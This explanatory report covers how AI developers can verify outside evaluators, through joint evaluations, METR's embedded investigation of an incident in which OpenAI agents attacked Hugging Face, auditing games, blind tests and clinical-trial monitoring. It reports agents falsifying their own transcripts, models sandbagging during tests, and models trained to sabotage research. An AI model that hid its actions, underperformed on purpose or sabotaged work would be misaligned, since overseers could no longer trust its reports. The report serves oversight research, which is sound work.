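In a joint evaluation, the two sides agree on the tests, divide or duplicate the runs, and analyse the results together. Government AI institutes have done this several times, mainly to learn about testing methods. In the first attempt, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school mathematics problems (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

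All three institutes had prompted the model in broadly the same way, but Singapore reported a score of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had extracted answers from the model's output differently, and they had set different limits on how much it could write while reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, which implies that roughly three fifths of the mistakes it had first attributed to the model came from its own testing.

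The institutes discovered the error because they ran the test separately before they compared results. If all three had started with Singapore's code, they would probably have agreed on a score that was too low. A principal and contractor that plan to work jointly should therefore each run a small part of the evaluation alone first.

On a reading comprehension test, the three scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The institutes had deliberately written different prompts, and the US institute had spent extra time refining its own, so the spread was not due to a mistake. Before comparing results, a principal and contractor need to agree on how much effort to put into getting a model to perform its best.

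Seah and colleagues describe the third exercise in the series, which was more carefully organised. In its hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran the same baseline to confirm that their set-ups matched. Each then changed one setting at a time, such as the token budget or the available tools. Institutes in Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

Matching set-ups did not protect the institutes from faults in the tasks they all used, including the misnamed file. A keyword search linked signs of trouble with the environment, such as missing files or unresponsive services, to 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. Better models might have found a way around these problems, but the scores may still have understated what the two models could do. The institutes found the faults by reading transcripts, and even exact agreement between their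 scores would not have revealed them.

Another part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, compared AI judges' verdicts with people's. But the people could see the AI verdicts while making their own, which may have inflated the agreement. Some disagreement is also legitimate. SG AISI and KR AISI (2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, note in a later joint test that automated and human verdicts may conflict because opinions differ about a task and its context.

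OpenAI and Anthropic tried a looser form of joint inspection in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and each relaxed some of its own safeguards to allow the other's testing. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports that the companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. Neither company attempted a precise comparison. Anthropic could not use tests that require a model's private reasoning, and its tools did not work with o3-pro, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

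Their findings sometimes differed. Anthropic concluded overall that OpenAI's o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while OpenAI (2025) found that o4-mini did poorly in its tests for scheming. Several things could explain such differences. The companies used different scenarios, and OpenAI usually tested the Claude models with reasoning on, whereas Anthropic turned it off for its most labour-intensive set of tests. The automated graders also made mistakes. In one of OpenAI's tests of whether users could persuade a model to ignore its safeguards, Claude looked worse than OpenAI's o3 until OpenAI accounted for grading errors.

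An exchange like this is therefore a poor way to check whether the other party tested carefully, because a difference in results could have many causes. It is much better at exposing gaps in a company's own tests. OpenAI said that Anthropic had covered areas outside OpenAI's usual priorities, such as whether a model would report its user's wrongdoing to outsiders.

### When the principal has its own decisions to defend

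A principal that approved the set-up or helped to run the tests shares responsibility for the result. If someone later finds a fault, the principal can't blame the contractor without admitting that its own staff missed it too. The principal may also be less inclined to look for faults.

The European Union has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices. Before many devices can go on sale, a notified body, usually a private firm, has to certify them. The national authority that approves a notified body also supervises it, so an authority that finds serious failings may have to admit that its approval was a mistake. Maxwell reports in *Much ground already covered by joint assessments of EU notified bodies* that a voluntary programme of joint assessments began in January 2013, with assessors from other countries and the European Commission taking part.

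SRA's *Report highlights flaws among EU device notified bodies* described the results up to May 2014 as "both reassuring and concerning" to regulators. One concern, reported in Clinica's *EU notified body joint assessments*, was that a number of notified bodies could not provide enough evidence that the staff who assessed devices had suitable qualifications and experience. This doesn't prove that they approved unsafe devices. A principal would want similar evidence about an AI contractor's staff, and could ask who read the transcripts and what qualified them to judge a hacking or biology task.

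SRA's *New-style joint audits of EU medtech notified bodies start to bite* reported that the audits appeared to be having some effect, and they later became part of the EU's formal approval process. Under the rules reproduced by MedDeviceGuide, the national authority first reviews a firm's application. The Commission and a group of national regulators then appoint a team of normally three experts, one representing the Commission and the others from countries other than the applicant's. That group's guidance, MDCG's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022), covers reassessments as well as first approvals.

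A company that commissions AI evaluations could do something similar on a smaller scale. The people who agree on the set-up with the contractor should not later decide whether the evaluation was good enough, and at least one reviewer could come from outside the company.

### Working inside the company: METR at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the most detailed public account of how embedded evaluators work. It shows how much the outcome can depend on going back for more data. METR had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the METR team back twice.

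| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Too uncertain about the data to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The set held only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The set held the vast majority of the relevant activity |

OpenAI had selected the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. To find out how much this search had missed, METR took random messages from the board where the agents communicated and tried to trace each one to an agent in its set of transcripts. It could trace only three of the 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

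For the last visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied the transcripts of all agents that had used the main message board in that period. METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that created them and another six to a likely author. This result would be unlikely if agents outside the set had written more than about 5% of the messages. Any principal that receives a selection of transcripts can use the same method if it has a second record, such as network logs, to sample from.

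The extra data changed METR's findings as well as its confidence in them. METR learned only on the last visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command when the agent had run another. It found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but they show that a transcript is not always a complete record.

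The investigation also corrected the public belief that one or two agents were responsible for the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Working so closely with OpenAI restricted what METR could investigate and publish. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered, and the agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

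METR was also unusually frank about the pressure on its own judgement. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI had not paid METR for the work, so refusing a fee does not remove this pressure.

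METR also depended on OpenAI for its tools. It analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Around 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that some of its answers were misleading. An analysis model from another developer would have been a useful check.

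OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. METR had not seen it beforehand, but the report says that METR's assessment informed OpenAI's analysis. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would have been. To keep their findings more independent, embedded evaluators and company staff can each write down and date their conclusions before discussing them, and keep those first versions.

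## Testing evaluators when no one knows the right answer

Two evaluators who write down their conclusions separately may agree and still both be wrong. If they disagree, somebody has to decide who is right, and for many questions about AI models nobody can. To get around this, the principal can create cases whose answers it knows, or collect reports from several evaluators and infer how good they are from their agreements and disagreements.

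### Planting a known problem

A planted case can be a whole model trained to misbehave or a smaller fault that tests one step of the work. For example, editing a transcript tests how carefully the contractor's staff read, and giving an environment access to an address it shouldn't reach tests whether they check the set-up. The principal should write down beforehand what counts as finding the problem, because otherwise a report that calls a model "somewhat unreliable" could be counted as finding it. The principal should also send some models with no planted problem, because otherwise a contractor that reports a problem in every model would get a perfect score.

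A handful of cases gives only a rough estimate of a contractor's detection rate. If a contractor finds 8 of 10 planted problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so the contractor might miss half of such problems or hardly any. Finding 80 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 71% to 87%. Editing 100 transcripts costs far less than training 100 models, so a principal will usually learn more about how well a contractor reads transcripts than about how well it searches for problems in a model.

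Software companies can test their security staff in the same way. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions the practice of inserting flaws into a program to learn how often the testers find them.

### Auditing games

AI researchers call this kind of test an auditing game. One team gives a model a hidden problem, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking, and three found it.

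Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent solved it in 13% of attempts, and that running many agents and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to solving it. A contractor that can only chat with a model might therefore fail such a test however skilled it is. To make the test fair, the principal should give the contractor the same access as in its ordinary work.

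Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and Anthropic considered it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. AI agents can replay a game as often as necessary, because they start each run without knowing the answer. But they sometimes fail in ways people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation, so their results are weak evidence of how a human team would perform.

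Sheshadri and colleagues used agents to play such games on a much larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, using each combination of two methods for planting the behaviour and two for training the model not to confess it. An agent with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. The agent could make ten guesses per run, which is generous.

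How the problems were planted mattered as much as which tools the agent used. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. A principal could therefore more than halve a contractor's apparent detection rate by planting the same problems differently. Nobody knows which method produces problems most like those that arise on their own.

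A game run by the UK's AI Security Institute shows why the set should include sound models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests (sandbagging). The other three were sound but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that could mislead an auditor. A team of three or four people spent up to 160 person-hours on the five models and classified one correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three sound ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team found the one it had missed but still got only two of the five right, the same score it would have got by accusing every model.

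Training the models on correct answers restored the sandbagging models' hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. It therefore works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues say they could not estimate a detection rate because they had too few models and only one team.

Anthropic had more success in a game with easier targets. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work openly and added two without that training. An AI agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job before Anthropic's real releases then correctly identified all five within two hours.

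The agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but this evidence didn't show up in the overall summary or the average scores because all five models also misbehaved in vaguer ways. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. This is a rare direct comparison of summaries and averages with case-level review on the same material, with a known right answer, and case-level review did much better. The test was easy, so a principal would learn more from a contractor failing it than from one passing.

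### Faults planted in research

Someone checking a contractor's work has to judge a whole project as well as a model. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. A researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions that reached misleading conclusions. Together these contained 33 planted faults, including bad experimental design, errors in code and selective reporting. Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits. They had the full record of each project, help from AI models and unlimited computing power to repeat experiments, but only 90 minutes of working time per audit.

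The auditors fully identified a planted fault in 17% of the cases where they could have done so, and partly identified it in another 9%. They could barely tell which projects were sabotaged. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the sabotaged project's auditor was the more suspicious 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Fable 5.1, the AI auditor that was best at identifying faults, fully identified 32% of them without running any experiments, though its lead over people could be due to chance.

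These results are discouraging for case-level review, but the test was harder than checking an honest contractor. The saboteur was an expert who knew the true result and chose faults that would be hard to see, whereas a careless contractor doesn't try to hide its mistakes. A principal could also spend far more than 90 minutes on an important project. In one way the test was easier, because the auditors knew that about half of the projects were sabotaged, which should have made them more suspicious than someone checking a contractor they trust.

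### Why the contractor should not know which cases are tests

Medical laboratories have long experience with planted cases. In a proficiency test, an outside organization that knows what is in a set of samples sends them to a laboratory and checks its results. The laboratory knows which samples are part of an open test, but in a blind test they are disguised as samples from ordinary patients.

Open and blind tests can give very different results. In *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) sent the same blood samples to as many as 42 laboratories, both openly and blind. They found that 4.5% of results were unacceptable in the open test, compared with 17.7% in the blind test. The researchers estimate that around 60% of the laboratories made special efforts on the open samples, but that in most cases the difference was too small to matter clinically.

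*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains how laboratories can improve their results in open tests, where they know they are being tested. Some measure a test sample several times and report the average, but would measure an ordinary sample once. Others reportedly stop their other work and recalibrate their instruments. An AI contractor that recognised a test model could likewise assign its best staff to it or run three times as many tasks as usual.

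Blind tests are harder to organise than open ones. *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988) studied 50 commercial laboratories. They appeared to miss more drugs in blind samples than in open ones, but the researchers had significant difficulty carrying out the blind part.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has made blind testing routine. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a programme that covers six sections, from toxicology to fingerprints. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works for examiners who judge whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases. Staff from a separate quality division fire the guns, often mark the bullets with ultraviolet ink that the examiners can't see, and package everything the way the police do.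 They submit about one such case a month, roughly 5% of the firearms section's work.

In 51 blind cases up to June 2021, the examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled one out. But they answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the pairs that came from the same gun and 74% of those that came from different guns. The center counts this answer as satisfactory if the evidence justifies it, and it had deliberately submitted some poor evidence. That rule is reasonable, but an examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would never make an error. A principal that plants a deceptive model has to decide in advance how to score a report of "no clear evidence of deception". For measuring a detection rate, it should count as a miss, because the company might well release the model based on that report.

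Some blind tests would be easier for AI companies to run than others. A company that supplies the transcripts a contractor reads can mix in a few edited ones. If the contractor produces the transcripts itself, the company has to plant the problem in the model or the environment. A contractor often knows which model is about to be released and would probably notice an extra engagement. But companies sometimes send several versions of a model at once, and one of them could contain a planted problem.

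### Are planted problems easier to find?

Many of them probably are. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model in one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, whereas a problem that develops over all of training may be more diffuse. The contractor has probably also thought of the same problems as the principal.

Some planted problems may be harder to detect than real ones, though. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning.

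Detection rates can also change from one model to the next. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an AI judge's error rates may depend on the transcripts it reads, so a principal can't assume that rates measured on one agent will hold for another. The same probably applies to people, who may recognise one model's style of lying better than another's.

A clean report is weaker evidence of safety if the contractor finds natural flaws less often than planted ones. In the earlier example, the model has a 30% chance of a serious flaw and the contractor finds 80% of planted flaws. If it finds natural flaws equally often, its clean report lowers the chance of a serious flaw to about 8%. If it finds them half as often, the chance is still about 20%. Planted cases are therefore better for comparing contractors, or for identifying a very poor one, than for calculating how safe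 a model is. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to calibrating an instrument, where passing does not guarantee accurate measurements in the field but failing invalidates any claim to accuracy.

### Estimating missed problems from overlap

Planted cases can't show how many natural problems a contractor missed in a particular model. If two evaluators search the same model separately, for example because the principal re-inspects it in parallel, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second sample and see how many are marked.

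Suppose one evaluator finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second evaluator found 10 of the first one's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of all problems. If its 15 problems are half of the total, there are 30. In general, if the evaluators find n₁ and n₂ problems with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

Together the two evaluators found 25 different problems, so both missed about 5 of the estimated 30. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. An approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 25, the number already found, to about 36.

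The estimate also depends on which findings count as the same. One evaluator may write that the model lied about its test results and the other that it exaggerated its success, which may or may not be the same finding. The table shows how much the estimate changes with the number of matches.

| Problems in common | Estimated total | Found by at least one evaluator | Estimated number missed by both |
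|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 43 | 28 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 13 | 23 | 22 | 1 |
| 14 | 21 | 21 | 0 |

With 14 problems in common, the two evaluators appear to have found everything, but they may both have missed the same problems. The formula assumes that their searches are independent, so that a problem the first evaluator found is no easier for the second to find than any other. This is rarely true, because some problems are easier for everyone to find.

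For example, suppose a model has 100 problems, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each evaluator finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 50 problems, and on average they have 41 in common. The formula estimates a total of 61 problems. The evaluators have found 59 between them, so they seem to have missed only 2, when they have missed 41.

The planted faults in Shenoy and colleagues' study can be used to check how common such shared blind spots are. Three to six auditors looked at each fault, and they missed it 74% of the time. If all the faults had been equally hard to find and the auditors' misses independent, about 8 of the 33 would have gone undetected. In fact 16 did, and no auditor identified any of them even partly.

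Security researchers have run into both difficulties. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture-recapture for flaws found by fuzzing (feeding a program many unusual inputs to make it crash), because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw and because the searches are not independent. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that people rediscover severe flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers more often than other flaws. A principal can reduce the resulting bias by estimating severe and minor problems separately, but problems of the same severity will still differ in how hard they are to find.

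The estimate can also be too high. If one evaluator concentrates on hacking and the other on deception, they will have few findings in common even if each has searched its own area thoroughly. Both therefore need the same scope. Even then, shared blind spots usually push the estimate down, so a principal should treat the estimated number of missed problems as a minimum. An estimate of 15 is a good reason to keep searching, and problems may remain even if the estimate is zero.

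### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Capture-recapture assumes that every reported problem is real. When evaluators disagree about whether a transcript shows a problem, the principal needs to know whom to believe. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing the right answers. It relies on accurate raters agreeing with one another more often than inaccurate ones do.

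Suppose three raters, A, B and C, each judge whether the same 100 transcripts contain a problem. A and B agree on 74 of them, A and C on 66, and B and C on 62. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each rater is equally likely to be wrong about a transcript with a problem and one without. If a rater's accuracy is a, let c = 2a − 1, so that c is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who guesses. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, and if their errors are independent, their rate of agreement works out as

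(1 + c₁c₂) / 2

The three agreement rates therefore give three products: 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives A's value squared:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

A's value of c is 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

The full method also allows each rater's miss rate to differ from their false-alarm rate. A common procedure first treats the majority vote as the right answer and estimates each rater's two error rates against it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each transcript contains a problem, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

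The results can change a verdict. Suppose half of the transcripts contain a problem, and A reports one in a transcript that B and C both cleared. A majority vote would clear the transcript, but given the three evaluators' accuracies, the chance that it contains a problem is about 49%, so somebody should read it again.

But the agreement rates alone can't show whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. Raters who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree exactly as often as A, B and C do. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI judges, chooses the set of accuracy rates that fits the majority votes. This is sensible unless most of the judges make the same mistake.

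The method also assumes that, given the true answer, the raters' errors are independent. When they aren't, it can rank the best rater last. Suppose A is still right 90% of the time, but B and C rely on the same AI model to read transcripts, always give the same answer, and are right 70% of the time. B and C now agree on all 100 transcripts, and each agrees with A on 66. The same arithmetic gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 66%.

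Real AI judges are not identical, but they share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. That sounds low, but a standard formula for the number of independent judges that k correlated ones are worth is

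k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the average correlation. For ten judges it gives about 3.5. The most accurate judges shared even more of their errors, including judges from different companies. A principal that hires a second contractor because it uses another company's model may therefore gain less than it expects.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. Planted transcripts could provide these examples. Statistical methods can reduce the number of known right answers a principal needs, but a principal with none can't tell whether the judges agree because they are right or because they make the same mistake.

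### Paying evaluators to agree

Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes meant to encourage evaluators to work carefully by basing their pay on how their reports compare. In the simplest scheme, two evaluators judge the same transcript and earn a bonus if they give the same answer. If one reads carefully and reports honestly, the other has the best chance of matching by doing the same.

However, if one evaluator clears every transcript without reading it, the other can match it perfectly by doing the same. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that every scheme of this kind has such an uninformative equilibrium, in which the reports contain no information but no evaluator gains by changing strategy alone. Evaluators usually have less work to do in this equilibrium than in the honest one.

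Later schemes compare reports across many cases and subtract the agreement that would arise by chance, much as Cohen's kappa does, so two evaluators who clear every case earn nothing. But evaluators can still coordinate on something easy to see. If both report a problem whenever a transcript is unusually long, they will agree perfectly, and far more often than by chance, without reading any of the transcripts. Gao and colleagues prove that a scheme based only on the evaluators' reports can't guarantee that honest, careful work earns the highest reward, unless its designer knows in advance how the evaluators' observations are distributed. AI contractors could agree without conspiring if they all passed on the verdicts of the same automated scanner.

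Gao and colleagues' alternative is to check a random share of the reports against those of a trusted evaluator, reward agreement with the trusted report, and pay a fixed amount for everything else. A repeat measurement can serve as the trusted report, as it did for pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. If the principal checks a share p of the cases, careful work costs c per case, and it raises the expected reward on a checked case by G, then careful work pays when

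pG ≥ c

For example, suppose 60% of transcripts are clean, a careful evaluator is right 90% of the time, and reading a transcript carefully costs $100. The trusted evaluator is always right, and a checked report earns $1,000 if it is correct. A careful evaluator expects $900 from a check, and one that clears everything expects $600. G is therefore $300, and the principal has to check one transcript in three.

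Now suppose the principal adds peer prediction, replacing the fixed payment on unchecked transcripts with a $1,000 bonus for matching a colleague's verdict. If the colleague clears everything, a careful evaluator matches only 58% of the time and loses an average of $420 on each unchecked transcript. The principal would have to check about 72% of the transcripts to make reading them worthwhile for this evaluator. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, none of the general-purpose peer-prediction schemes they knew of could make honest work the best arrangement for everyone with fewer checks than the fixed-payment scheme needs.

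A bonus for agreement can still help maintain careful work that already exists, even though it makes careless work harder to correct. If the colleague in the example already reads carefully, a careful evaluator matches 82% of the time and a careless one 58%. The difference is worth $240, which more than covers the cost of reading, so the principal does not need to check anything. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported honestly and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

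Gao and colleagues also discuss a design by de Alfaro and others that makes better use of a few trusted reports. Students grade one another's work and are arranged in layers. The teacher checks the top layer, and students in the layers below are rewarded based on how their grades compare with other students' grades. If the incentives at the top are strong enough, honest grading is the only equilibrium. The design requires all the students to know their layer. It would also be hard to copy in AI evaluation, which has only a few dozen organisations.

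Spot checks also have limits. Gao and colleagues assume that rewards cost the principal nothing, as with grades or points, but an AI company pays its contractors money. They also assume that a trusted evaluator exists. Nobody may be reliable enough to judge a question such as whether a model would secretly work against its developer, in which case the principal has to rely on planted cases instead.

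Evaluators also have less incentive to read carefully when problems are rare. If only 1% of transcripts contain a problem, an evaluator that clears everything is right 99% of the time. In the example above, even a perfect reader would then earn only $10 more per check than a careless one, so no amount of random checking would cover the $100 cost of reading. The principal can fix this by planting problems in half of the transcripts it uses as checks. A careful reader then gains $400 per check, and checks have to make up a quarter of the workload to cover the cost of reading. If they make up only 5%, as in Houston, the reward for a correct answer has to rise to $5,000.

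## Randomised trials of monitoring in clinical research

A principal can estimate what its contractor misses by planting problems or comparing evaluators, but these methods don't show whether closer oversight would improve the contractor's work. Clinical researchers have tested the effect of oversight directly by randomly assigning hospitals to more or less of it and then looking for errors.

The sponsor of a clinical trial, usually a drug company or a university, is in much the same position as the principal in an AI evaluation. It relies on hospitals and clinics, known as sites, to treat the patients and record what happens, and it often hires an outside firm to manage the sites. The sponsor has to judge how carefully each site worked, because nobody yet knows the drug's true effect and so the sponsor can't check the site's results against it.

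CHIP's *Monitoring substudy* describes three ways to monitor a clinical trial. In central monitoring, the sponsor reviews the data that sites send in. In local monitoring, a site's own staff search medical records for anything they failed to report. In on-site monitoring, the sponsor's monitors visit the site and spend much of the visit on source data verification (checking the submitted data against the original medical records). Central monitoring is roughly equivalent to watching outcome metrics, and source data verification to case-level review. Klatte (2022), in *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency*, cites an estimate that source data verification can use up to 25% of a sponsor's trial budget.

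### More looking finds more errors

The number of errors that monitors report depends on how many errors there are and on how hard the monitors look. If a site has E errors, and monitors examine a share s of its records and notice a share d of the errors in them, they will report about

E × s × d

Suppose a site's records contain 100 errors. Monitors check 30% of the records and notice 60% of the errors in them, so they report 18. At a similar site, monitors check every record, and the staff become so careful that they make only 50 errors. These monitors also notice 60%, so they report 30. The second site looks worse in the monitors' reports, even though it has half as many errors.

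The opposite mistake is just as easy. If intensive monitoring had no effect on the staff, the monitors would report 60 errors instead of 18, and the sponsor might take this as proof that the extra checking had improved the trial. The number of findings can't by itself show whether quality improved. That requires measuring the remaining errors in the same way at both sites, preferably without knowing which site had more monitoring.

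Four studies have compared ways of monitoring on a large scale, and they dealt with this problem differently.

| Study | What it compared | Size | How researchers measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAMON | Reduced and extensive on-site monitoring | 213 sites in 11 trials | Independent auditors examined both groups without knowing which was which |
| OPTIMON | Reduced and full on-site monitoring | 83 sites in 22 studies | A committee that did not know the groups validated the remaining errors |
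| START substudy | Annual visits and no routine visits | 196 sites in one trial | They counted what the monitoring itself found |
| TEMPER | Visits triggered by metrics and visits to matched sites | 42 pairs of visits in 3 trials | Monitors carried out similar visits to both, and a committee reviewed serious findings without knowing the type of visit |

Only ADAMON and OPTIMON can show whether more monitoring left fewer errors. The START substudy shows what site visits add to other checks, and TEMPER shows whether metrics can be used to identify sites with problems.

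### Fewer visits: ADAMON and OPTIMON

Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues describe the German ADAMON study in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (2017). At about half the sites, monitors checked all the data for every patient against the source. At the others, how much they checked depended on the risk of the trial and how well the site was doing. In trials of intermediate risk, for example, monitors confirmed every patient's consent but checked other key data for as few as 20% of patients if the site had no noticeable problems. Extensively monitored sites received 5.4 visits on average, and sites with risk-adapted monitoring received 2.7.

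Auditors then examined the records of 1,618 patients, mostly after treatment had ended. They looked for major errors in consent, patient selection, treatment, measurement of the outcome, and reporting of serious adverse events such as deaths. They did not count errors that sites had already corrected because of monitoring. They found at least one major error in 64% of patients at extensively monitored sites and 59% at the others. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, the researchers found practically no difference between the two groups. The confidence interval was consistent with extensive monitoring reducing the share of patients with a major error by at most 8.2 percentage points.

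This bound is more informative than the study's formal result, that reduced monitoring was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a preset margin. The researchers had expected errors in 5% to 10% of patients, and at those rates the margin allowed an increase from 7% to 12%. At the much higher rates they found, the same margin would have allowed an increase from 60% to about 73%, which few sponsors would consider harmless.

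ADAMON also shows that monitors' own reports can be misleading. Monitors reported problems in 62% of patients at extensively monitored sites and 33% at the other sites, although the auditors later found similar error rates. The difference arose because monitors checked fewer patients at the other sites. Among the patients they checked, they reported problems in 62% at the extensively monitored sites and 64% at the others.

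The monitors got some errors corrected. Of 432 patients whose consent process they had faulted, 298 had no consent problem left when the auditors came. Extensive monitoring may also have helped with safety reports. Among serious adverse events that sites had reported late or not at all, 18% were still unreported at extensively monitored sites, compared with 31% at the others. But the monitors had reported nothing about 76 of the 210 patients whose consent process the auditors faulted.

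More importantly, monitoring did not seem to prevent errors. Patients who joined a site later in a trial had no fewer errors than those who joined earlier. Many errors could not be corrected afterwards, such as a missed blood test before a treatment cycle. Brosteanu and colleagues blame much of the high error rate on trial rules that were too complicated, ambiguous or at odds with normal hospital practice. In some trials, sponsors also responded weakly to problems that monitors reported, so more visits would only have produced more reports without adequate follow-up.

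OPTIMON, a similar French study, gave a less reassuring result. Klatte reports that researchers analysed 759 participants at 68 of the 83 sites, excluding the other 15 because they had recruited too few. A major error remained for 40% of participants under reduced monitoring and 34% under full monitoring. The researchers estimated a relative difference of 8% in favour of full monitoring, with an upper confidence limit of 22%. They had decided in advance to accept no more than 11%, so they could not conclude that reduced monitoring was good enough. Full monitoring cost 3.4 times as much in travel and monitors' time.

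The largest difference in OPTIMON was in eligibility. With reduced monitoring, 12% of participants had a major eligibility error, compared with 6% under full monitoring. Consent errors were less common with reduced monitoring, at 7% compared with 10%. This may be because staff in the reduced group checked consent forms remotely, using a procedure designed for that purpose. This targeted check seems to have worked better than general checking.

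### What annual visits added in START

START was an international trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. In *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 99 of START's sites to annual monitoring visits and 97 to no routine visits. All 196 sites had central monitoring and checked their own records twice a year.

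Monitoring found a violation for 134 of 2,107 participants (6.4%) at visited sites and 85 of 2,264 (3.8%) at the others. No independent team examined both groups afterwards, so these figures can't show whether visits improved the work. Because sites were assigned visits at random, the two groups probably began with similar violation rates. If so, central and local checks alone found about three fifths of the violations that all the checks found together. Their share of all violations could be lower, because visits may also have prevented some violations or missed others.

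Site visits mattered most for detecting ineligible participants. At visited sites, monitoring found 12 participants who should not have been in the trial, compared with one at the other sites. Central staff may have had little chance of noticing these cases if the submitted data looked normal and the problem was in the medical records. Site staff were the first to identify 38% of the eligibility violations.

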